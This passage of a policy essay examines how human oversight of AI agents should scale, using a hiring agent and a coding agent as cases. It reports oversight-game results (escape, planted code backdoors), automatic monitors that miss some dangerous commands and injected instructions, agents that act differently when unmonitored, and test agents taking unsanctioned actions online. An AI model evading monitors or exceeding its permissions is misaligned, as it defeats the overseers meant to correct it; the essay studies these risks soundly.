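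Anthropic's earlier research on agents' autonomy found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. Anthropic argued that laws shouldn't require people to approve every action but should focus on whether they can monitor an agent and intervene. The testers' results support not requiring approval for every action. There is less evidence for focusing on monitoring and intervention, and most of it comes from software, which is unusually easy to check because a person can run it and see whether it works.

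### When attention isn't enough

A careful overseer can still fail if the system is much more capable than she is. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) by having AI models play four games in which one model guards against another that tries to get past it. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess. A guard rated 400 points below its opponent in a game has an expected chance of winning of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent.

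General ability doesn't translate equally into skill at every game, so the researchers fitted a line for each. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
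| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |

Debate looks like the exception partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates already account for intermediate overseers where those would help. In general, oversight succeeded less often as the capability gap between the system and its overseer grew.

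We can't conclude from these figures that our employee would catch a tenth of a very capable agent's errors. The overseers were AI models, and the researchers told the other side to deceive them, whereas a hiring agent's mistakes are usually unintentional. The games were also much simpler than real work. But oversight at work probably also depends on the task as well as the gap in capability. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents gained almost nothing. A company might therefore be able to arrange the work so that its overseer has the advantage. But while it can replace an AI overseer with a stronger one, its employee will have much the same abilities when the next model arrives.

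### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14(4) lists five things an overseer must be able to do, and more capable systems make some of them harder than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of oversight assume a classifier that gives its output to a person. Agents fit that assumption less well because they also act.

The first ability is to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to watch for anomalies. A system gets harder to understand as it becomes more capable, especially if its remaining weaknesses are rare and odd. Anomalies are easier to find in aggregate data, since a chart of rejection rates works as well for 40,000 applications as for 400. But a chart won't show why an agent acted as it did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute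 (AISI), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening.

An employee can still stay aware of automation bias when the agent is nearly always right, but this helps her less because it doesn't tell her which result to doubt. After 50 approvals in a row, she may not be thinking about the bias at all.

Interpreting the output correctly depends most on expertise. Anyone can read a ranking of job applicants, but understanding a long change to a company's software takes a good programmer. Even the advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to fix more than two in five hidden defects. For now, a company can often hire someone more skilled to review the output, but it won't have that option once a system outperforms every available expert at the task.

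An overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. A more capable system doesn't remove that power, but it makes it harder to know when to use it. Speed also makes mistakes harder to reverse. If an agent has taken 100 further steps since its mistake, the overseer also has to undo those that depended on it.

The volume of work also limits how often she can use this power sensibly, and a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how many reviewers it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both 76 per cent reliable, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. For our employer's 400 applications, that would mean 157 reviews a day with the first system and 118 with the second. At three minutes each, the reviews would take almost eight hours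 with the first and about six with the second.

Stopping the system, the fifth ability, needs the least expertise, but the overseer has to be there in time. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the longest stretches that Anthropic's coding agent worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. A user who has a stop button but checks only at the end of such a stretch is too late to interrupt the work.

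A provider could offer a working stop button long after people could no longer judge the system's output. The button alone isn't enough for a hiring agent, because Article 14 also expects the overseer to interpret results and reverse individual ones.

### Can AI help people oversee AI?

People can use AI to help them oversee powerful systems. Researchers have developed methods, called scalable oversight, that are meant to let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The methods listed in *Confirmation bias* (2025) include debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a judge, and self-critique, in which a model looks for flaws in its own work. Using one AI agent to monitor another is already typical in practice, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

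In Anthropic's study, an automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that testers saw (89 per cent), and it did as well late in a session as early on. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the check let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, so on these figures the person adds almost nothing.

However, the comparison covers only dangerous commands. Anthropic does not report how often the check and the testers would stop a harmless one, so there is a value for *d* but none for *f*. A wrongful block probably does little harm, since the agent usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user.

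The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic checks are better than constant requests for approval, but he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and he worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as a software package that tells it to download something malicious. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks of this general kind succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the check on. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried a broader set of invented attacks, and the check missed 7 per cent of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

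Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live software, even though its testers did so badly. Sitting down to examine one important change is a different job from clicking through requests while trying to finish a project.

AI can also advise a human overseer instead of replacing one, but the overseer may then adopt its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where human judgement should have been most valuable. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the model had got right. On the 76 it had got wrong, their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and more often than not they chose a wrong answer the model had suggested.

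The overseer therefore needs to know whether she can trust the helper. Suppose a coding agent attempts something dangerous in 1 per cent of its actions and a helper model blocks 89 per cent of those attempts. About one action in 900 would be dangerous and get through. But this estimate holds only if the helper catches the agent's real mistakes as reliably as it catches planted ones. If both models learned from similar data and share a blind spot, the helper could miss exactly the errors the agent makes.

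Adding more helpers doesn't remove this problem. In what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, people use a weak model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to work, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time succeeds only 73 per cent of the time. A longer chain can still be the better choice, because smaller steps are safer. But Engels and colleagues found that a single step worked best in games that strongly favoured the system under supervision.

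An AI check can't replace the person Article 14 requires, but it could change what that person does. Instead of reading 400 applications, our employee could test the helper on thousands of old ones with planted errors. She wouldn't have to stay alert for a mistake that occurs once a week. But someone would have to think of the errors to plant, and the most important ones may be those only a more capable system would make.

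## Should oversight depend on use, capability or autonomy?

When the provider of the hiring agent replaces its model with a stronger one, the employee's job gets harder, but the employer still uses the agent to choose whom to hire. A duty triggered by use would therefore stay the same, while one triggered by capability would grow. A duty triggered by autonomy would grow only if the employer also let the agent do more without asking. Under the AI Act, the duties for AI systems depend mainly on how they are used, and the extra duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on capability.

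Use, capability and autonomy each have serious defenders as the trigger for oversight. Two of our employer's products are good test cases: the hiring agent, and the coding agent that changes the company's production software and can access its customer database.

### The case for use

The same mistake does more harm in some uses than in others. If a model confuses two people with the same name while planning a dinner, somebody sits at the wrong table, but if it does so while checking job applicants' backgrounds, somebody may be rejected because of a stranger's criminal record. A lawmaker who knows the use can work out who might suffer, how badly, and whether they can protect themselves, without knowing anything about the model. Duties based on use also stay proportionate, because a company that only sorts canteen suggestions doesn't have to pay for an overseer.

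The EU's high-risk rules depend mainly on what a system is used for. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) describes a more specialised version of this approach, in which each sector has its own rules because systems such as self-driving cars and classroom assistants go wrong in different ways. Such rules can be very specific. For example, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for what is effectively a driving test for the vehicle (Reed, Austria and colleagues, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026).

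Use is also the natural trigger for any duty that shouldn't depend on how capable the AI system is. If a job applicant is entitled to have a person consider her case, that is because of what she stands to lose. She could lose the same job whichever model ranks her, so she keeps that entitlement when the provider updates the model.

The trigger works well for the hiring agent. The duty applies before the agent reads its first CV, and the employer can't escape it by buying a weaker model. This matters because unfair hiring software can be very simple. The "generic" AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment strongly favoured men but used just six facts about each person, so no plausible capability threshold would cover it.

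Basing oversight on use works badly for the coding agent. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when a company starts using it and fairly stable risks afterwards. Software maintenance counts as a single use, but in one week the agent might correct a spelling mistake, rewrite the payment system and move every customer's records to a new server. If lawmakers listed software maintenance as high-risk, the oversight duty would cover even the spelling mistake, but if they didn't, nobody would have to oversee the server move.

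Some of the worst harms, such as a system escaping human control or a criminal using one for cyberattacks, fall outside any system's stated purpose. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing with some safeguards switched off took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that it hadn't reconsidered the agents' internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. The tests had the same purpose as earlier tests on less capable models, and a list of dangerous uses would be unlikely to include safety testing.

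### The case for capability

A duty based on capability can apply before anyone has thought of a harmful use. A model that can break into a server has that ability whether a company puts it in a coding agent or a customer-service chatbot. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that as models become more capable, people will probably use them more widely and rely on them more, so more is at stake when they fail.

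Capability also affects whether a person can judge the output, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain through the complexity of an agent's goals. An overseer can check an agent that summarises documents by comparing its summaries with ones that people wrote. An agent that plans over a long period and balances competing aims is much harder to check, because the overseer may not be able to tell whether it chose well. Overseeing such an agent may take better technical tools as well as more people. A duty that ignored capability could leave an employer with enough reviewers but without the means for them to judge the agent's work.

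For the coding agent, a capability trigger covers a danger that the list of uses misses. If the model is good at finding security flaws, its access to the company's live systems deserves attention whatever its instructions are. But the same model also drafts the company's letters. If every user of a highly capable model had to provide an overseer, the employer would need one for the letters too, and so would most offices once such models became common. Yet an employer with a crude, biased hiring program would not need an overseer.

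Capability is a better trigger for duties on the model's developer than for duties on the employer. The developer can test the model before anyone uses it and can hold it back. Its tests are useful to every customer, but they can't show how closely any one customer should supervise the model.

Capability is also hard to measure, partly because it isn't fixed when training ends. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how developers and users get more from a model by letting it reason for longer or try many answers, and by giving it tools and memory. Regulators have therefore mostly chosen to use training compute, a number they can obtain earlier and more easily.

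### Is training compute good enough?

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, think training compute is the best measure available for deciding which models to examine. It correlates with capability and is easy to estimate in advance, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without learning the developer's secrets. It also tracks cost, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them. Capability tests are a better guide to risk but come later, and nobody knows before a model's release how many users it will have.

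*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes the best-known case against compute thresholds. It argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

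Heim and Koessler's own figures give some support to this. They cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU threshold, could then perform like one trained with between 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵. Counting the compute used for the improvements wouldn't bring the model over the threshold, since fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually takes only about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run.

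Computation during use creates a bigger gap, because the thresholds count only training. According to Ansari, a model that reasons longer or samples many answers may need only 10²⁴ training operations to reach an ability that would normally require 10²⁶. Ansari presents this hundredfold reduction as a possibility rather than a measurement, but even a much smaller one would matter.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts for the end of 2028 of 81 models above 10²⁶ and 165 above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, which is more than the number of staff the AI Office had in late 2025.

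It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods are a reason to lower it. But evidence that models just above it are harmless would be a reason to raise it, and so would growth in the number of small developers who cross it. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, suggests thresholds that change over time, along with other ways of choosing which models to examine. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in the answer.

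The two sides are closer than Hooker's language suggests. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They want to use it only as an initial filter that leads to notification and testing, and complain that Hooker overlooks this limited role. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also defends thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to preselect models. The developer of a wrongly included model does some unnecessary tests, and a regulator with the power to designate models, such as the European Commission, can add any that the filter misses.

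Hooker's objection seems decisive when the duty is to supervise an agent at work. Our employer's hiring agent, coding agent and letter-writing tool all run on one model, so they share the same training compute, and we can't use it to tell which of them needs a person watching. Heim and Koessler would probably agree, since they say that compute alone generally shouldn't determine what safeguards a model needs, and that most AI rules shouldn't depend on it at all.

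### The case for autonomy

An employer can find out how much autonomy its agent has, because someone decided whether it may send a rejection or release code without approval. Autonomy also directly affects oversight, because the more an agent may do alone, the more of its actions take effect before anyone reviews them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want the strength of oversight to match an agent's independence. They would accept periodic review for an agent that does one narrow task, but say that highly autonomous agents may need continuous monitoring and a way to override them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, uses Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy and requires stricter controls at higher levels.

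Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to enforce these levels. An independent body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would run its own tests. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and working environment, and a change to any of them could invalidate it. If our employer's coding agent gained a tool for editing the customer database, it would need a new certificate. It would also need one if its model were replaced, so a scheme based on autonomy could still respond to growing capability.

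A weakness of the proposed test, though, is that it measures how much help the agent needs, which is largely a matter of capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help and, if it does well enough, gives it the highest autonomy level. If not, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice and so on until the agent succeeds. A stronger model could therefore move up a level even if its developer had made it ask permission before every command. For a legal duty, it would be simpler to inspect the agent's permissions and logs.

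A law would also need to define autonomy, and the leading accounts conflict. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025) grades agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. The paper calls an agent fully autonomous if it can do this beyond limits that people have set, and argues that nobody should build one. A developer can stop a fixed set of functions from contacting strangers, but can't foresee everything an agent will do with code it writes itself.

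A coding agent that must ask before running each command would have a low level of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, because a person is always involved. It could still be near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because it writes and runs new code. A hiring agent that sends 400 rejections a day with nobody watching would be at or near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. It would rank lower on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because it uses only functions that its developer wrote.

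Feng and colleagues' scale is more useful for the rejected applicants, since it reflects whether anybody looked at their applications. But it doesn't measure how much damage the agent could do, which matters to the company's customers. Feng and colleagues treat that as a separate property, called agency. An agent that works unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and very little agency.

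Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score agents on four properties, each from 0 to 5. One of these, "efficacy", combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
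| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, but the worst AlphaGo can do is lose a game. The scores are the two researchers' own judgements of systems that are now old, so the exact numbers matter less than the general point. An agent's profile can also change while its model stays the same. Our coding agent's efficacy would rise sharply if the company moved it from a test copy of the software to the live version.

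Autonomy is a good trigger for oversight of the coding agent. The company can require approval for changes to the database, let the agent correct spelling mistakes alone, and show an inspector the settings. But those settings don't determine how the agent will use the freedom they allow. Reed and colleagues distinguish between choosing a goal, which the user does, and choosing how to reach it, which the user leaves to the agent. If the company tells the agent to make the website faster, it might improve the code or delete old customer records.

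The hiring agent shows a worse problem with basing duties on autonomy, which is that an employer could reduce its duties by adding an approval button. If the agent only ranks applicants and an employee clicks "approve" 400 times, its formal autonomy is low, although it effectively decides who gets rejected. Feng and colleagues recognise that approval can become rubber-stamping and leave open how to prevent it. They also criticise company safety frameworks that treat an agent as safer because it can't earn money alone, when all it needs is a user's simple approval. A law based on autonomy would need something like the GDPR's test of meaningful involvement and, as under the GDPR, it would be difficult to prove what the reviewer actually did.

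### How much autonomy is too much?

Mitchell and colleagues weigh the benefits and risks of AI agents against particular values and conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. They find no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify those risks. As a warning, they cite a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

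The people in that example had a second source of information as well as a veto. Our employee has no such source when she looks at a ranking for 18 seconds. The example supports human control where people can check a machine's output against something else, but it is weaker support for adding a person who has only that output.

Mitchell and colleagues' objection to full autonomy also does not apply to most commercial agents. They accept "semi-autonomous" systems, in which people keep some control, and say these offer a better balance of risk and benefit. A coding agent confined to one service, with no access to the customer database, could qualify as semi-autonomous even if it wrote and ran code overnight. The argument is strongest against an agent that can rewrite its own limits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly call full autonomy undesirable unless the agent is wholly contained, has very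 limited capabilities and is robustly aligned with what people want.

Feng and colleagues are a little more permissive. They accept that a fully autonomous agent's risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but see a possible exception when the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

### Should a good record earn less oversight?

That exception points towards a rule under which agents with a good track record get less supervision, which is the opposite of a capability trigger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends something like this. It assumes that people can't approve every action once agents perform long and complex chains of them. It therefore recommends that developers use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than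 granted by default". Companies that use agents would still adjust supervision to how risky and reversible each action is.

There is a good case for reducing human review as an AI system becomes more reliable. A reviewer who adds more errors than she corrects isn't protecting anyone, and her time would be better spent on harder cases. Employers already treat people this way. Colleagues check every change a new programmer makes, but a year later they check only the important ones.

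Reed and colleagues give reasons to doubt the comparison between agents and staff. An agent can mistake correlation for causation in ways a person wouldn't, and may tolerate more or less risk than the company that uses it. A manager who has watched a programmer for a year can guess fairly well how she will handle something new, but a year of watching an agent is a less reliable guide.

It can also take a long time to build a convincing record. If an agent has probability *p* of making a serious mistake on each try, its chance of getting through *n* independent tries without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95 per cent confident that the coding agent does something disastrous in fewer than one action in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 actions without a disaster. At 1,000 actions a day, that would take 300 days, and the provider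 would probably have replaced the model by then.

The hiring agent is easier to test. To have the same confidence that it penalises applicants for a pregnancy in fewer than one case in 1,000, the employer needs about 3,000 applications without such a mistake, which arrive in less than eight working days. Checking them at three minutes each would take 150 hours, or about a month for one full-time employee. Earned autonomy is therefore more practical where mistakes are common enough to count and somebody can recognise them. Rare disasters are the hardest to rule out, and people most want a human in charge where those are possible.

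Even a long record of good behavior is of limited value if the agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and act otherwise when they don't. If an agent behaved well for a month only because it expected monitoring, an employer that then relaxed its checks would remove the reason for that behavior.

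"Proven capability" combines capability and track record, which often move in opposite directions. At release, a new model is usually more capable than its predecessor but has a shorter track record. A rule could sensibly tighten supervision when the model changes and relax it as evidence accumulates, but only if the evidence comes from the same model doing the same job with the same permissions.

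### Is anyone owed a human decision?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq questioned whether people should have a general right to a human decision at all. He asked whether such a right would make decisions more accurate, let people take part and hear reasons, make the state treat them as individuals, or prevent harm to others. He concluded that none of these grounds justifies it. Human judges, too, can be biased, ignore what people tell them, or give reasons that aren't the real ones.

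Huq instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would let people challenge a system that fell short on due process, privacy or equality. He was writing mainly about decisions by the state, but the rejected applicant could use the same right to demand an agent that had been tested for bias against career breaks. Under many current arrangements, a human reviewer spends 18 seconds on her case. If those were the only choices, she would be wise to choose the tested agent.

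One reply is that dignity requires a decision-maker who understands what rejection means to a person. This can justify proper human review but not token review, because an employee who clicks "approve" without reading is no better than the agent in this respect. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson based a version of this reply on equality in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argued that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment too. A machine would fail this condition however accurate it became, because unlike a human judge, it could never be a defendant.

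This explains better than accuracy does why many people want a human judge at a criminal trial. It applies less clearly to a first sift of 400 CVs, although every recruiter has presumably been a job applicant. For job applicants, a right to have a person reconsider a rejection on request might satisfy most of the desire for a human decision-maker, if that person had time to listen.

Another reply is that somebody must answer for the decision. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, explain that regulation normally holds people responsible because they know an activity's risks and can control them, and that autonomous agents weaken both assumptions. The model's developer and the employer each know only part of the risks, so Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the agent, but also hold its suppliers responsible according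 to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented.

This kind of accountability doesn't require a human to make each decision. As under the tracing condition for weapons, a manager who understood the hiring agent could answer for its results without reading any applications. So the argument from accountability is compatible with Huq's proposal, but the argument from dignity is not.

### Facts and purposes

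Suppose years of testing showed the hiring agent to be more accurate than any recruiter, equally fair to men and women, and truthful about its reasons. Someone who wanted a reviewer only to catch errors should then be willing to drop the reviewer. Huq would have few objections left, and the employer could relax its approvals under the Singapore Consensus. But those who believe that a person is owed a human judge would have no reason to change their minds, because they never claimed the judge would be more accurate. Better evidence can't settle this disagreement because it is about the purpose of oversight.

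The dispute over compute thresholds is almost entirely about facts. Hooker wants regulators to find dangerous models, as do Heim and Koessler, but they disagree about how well compute identifies those models and how soon it will stop doing so. Researchers can measure this, for example by checking how many of the models that test as most dangerous each year fall below the threshold.

Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on the factual claim that risk grows with autonomy, so a long safe record for very autonomous agents would weaken their case. But they also hold that people should always keep some control, even over a future system that could do everything a person can. A safe record alone wouldn't refute that view, because it is partly about who should be in charge.

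What should trigger oversight depends partly on its purpose. If oversight exists to respect an applicant's dignity, it should depend on use, because neither the system's capability nor its autonomy changes what the applicant stands to lose. If it exists to stop a system before a disaster, capability and autonomy matter more, since together they determine what the system could do before anyone intervened. If it exists to catch errors, all three matter. Use determines how much harm a mistake does, capability affects how often mistakes happen and how easily a person can spot them, and autonomy determines whether anyone can check for them before they take effect.

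A combined rule could treat our employer's agents differently. The hiring agent would need an overseer because of its use, even if it ran on a weak model and only made recommendations. The coding agent would need one for any irreversible action it could take alone, such as deleting customer records. Whenever the company changed the model in either agent, it would have to reconsider that agent's permissions and repeat its tests. The rule would cover the main gaps, but a company that changes models every few months would have to pay for the tests each time, which would give it a reason to describe each new model as a minor update.

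## Which laws and proposals scale oversight in other ways?

Canada's federal government already requires more human involvement when a system could do more harm, and has applied this method to a recruitment tool much like our employer's. Under several newer laws, governments monitor the companies that train the largest models. German and British traffic law lets a driver stop supervising once the authorities have approved the car.

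### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to private employers. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them, whether the systems run on fixed rules or generative AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of a CV-screening tool that picks candidates for interview.

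A department must work out a system's impact level before using it. These are the levels in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Level | Usual effects of a decision | Must a person make the final decision? | Who must approve the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | No | Nobody |
| II | Probably reversible and short-term | No | Nobody |
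| III | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Yes | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | Yes | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

From Level II upwards, outside experts must also review the system, and the department must publish their review or a summary of it before the system goes live.

The 2023 text sets no standard for how carefully the person at Levels III and IV must check the system's output. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that people at those levels review the output for accuracy and appropriateness. It also proposed that departments record human overrides and use them to find and correct problems. The government has since revised the Directive, and its May 2026 guidance still ties the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

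The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the questionnaire that departments fill in to find the level. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. Level III starts at 51 per cent of the risk points. Earning at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points lowers a project's risk score by 15 per cent.

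That discount can determine whether a human is needed. A project with 95 risk points scores 56 per cent, which is Level III. If it also has 62 points for safeguards, its risk score falls to about 81 points, or 48 per cent. That puts it in Level II, where the system may decide alone. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department awards itself the points. Under the instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, so a department that knows less about its system may end up with fewer duties.

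Capability has little direct weight in the score. The questions about the algorithm are worth 15 of the 169 points, compared with 52 for the impact on people and 55 for data. But under the Government of Canada's guide, an upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities is a significant change that calls for a new assessment, while routine retraining isn't. A department that moved its hiring agent to a much stronger model would therefore have to answer the questions again, though its answers might well lead to the same level.

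The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes the Secretariat's own pilot of Knockri, software that interviews job candidates and scores their answers for behavioural traits. Assessing 400 candidates in person would take more than 400 hours, according to the document. The assessment placed the project at Level I, so the Directive didn't require any human involvement in the project's decisions.

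"Little to no impact" is an odd description of a tool that can affect who gets a government job, and the EU's AI Act would probably class it as high-risk. The score was only one of several inputs, though, and the Secretariat planned to review every candidate whatever the score, let candidates choose an in-person assessment instead, and have people independently rate a sample of interviews. Level I didn't require anyone to review every candidate, so a busier department could skip that step.

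Federal managers must also follow the Government of Canada's *Artificial intelligence in the hiring process*. They may use AI to rank or score candidates only if they can explain the tool's role, its criteria, its assessment of each candidate and how they used the result. This is probably harder with more complex models, because a manager can explain a keyword filter more easily than a language model's judgement. The risk is that managers will simply repeat the model's own explanation of its assessment.

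### Governments that watch developers

In laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, "oversight" mostly means that an institution oversees the developer. This kind of oversight doesn't require anyone to look at individual decisions.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and creates a dedicated state office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published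 safety frameworks.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, bases some duties on how a system is used and others on how much computing power was used to train it. "High-impact" systems in listed areas, including recruitment, need human supervision. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to respond to incidents. Our employer's agent could therefore need a supervisor in Korea because of what it is used for, while the developer of its underlying model had safety duties because of the computing power used in training. The penalties are light. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year.

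The US Congress has not yet passed an equivalent law, but its members had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the newsletter Transformer, compares them.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Duties that vary with the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports | Introduced in the House in July and since revised |
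| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Put forward by Senator Adam Schiff; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to continuous supervision, but its evaluators would watch the developer and would never learn of the applicants our employer rejected.

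The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft from June. That draft applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to ArcaMax. The draft also called for licensed private auditors and penalties of $1 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The trade group NetChoice objected that the audits could expose trade secrets. Critics also disliked a three-year ban on state laws about model development, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes.

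*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced a narrower version on 23 July. That version would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Transformer reports that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

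Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

A regulator can also have strong powers but too few staff to use them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem for a proposed check on models before release, which would bind developers only to the extent that the responsible agency could keep up. If about five leading labs each released a major model every two months, the agency would have to finish an assessment every 12 days. The Institute suggests that with so few labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

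### When the driver may look away

Traffic law goes furthest in reducing human oversight as machines are shown to be more reliable. Since 2017, German drivers have been allowed to turn their attention from the road while an approved automated system drives, provided they stay ready to take over. A 2021 law also permits driverless vehicles in approved areas. The vehicle's keeper must appoint a "technical supervisor", who can switch it off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, because the vehicle must be able to stop safely on its own.

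Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorisation depends on whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim for such cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Once the government has authorised a car, the person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives itself, and the company behind the car becomes responsible instead. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

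These laws shift duties from the driver to the company, which avoids holding the person in the driving seat responsible for a car she no longer controls. But where the car can still prompt her to take over, it may do so after she has paid no attention to the road for an hour.

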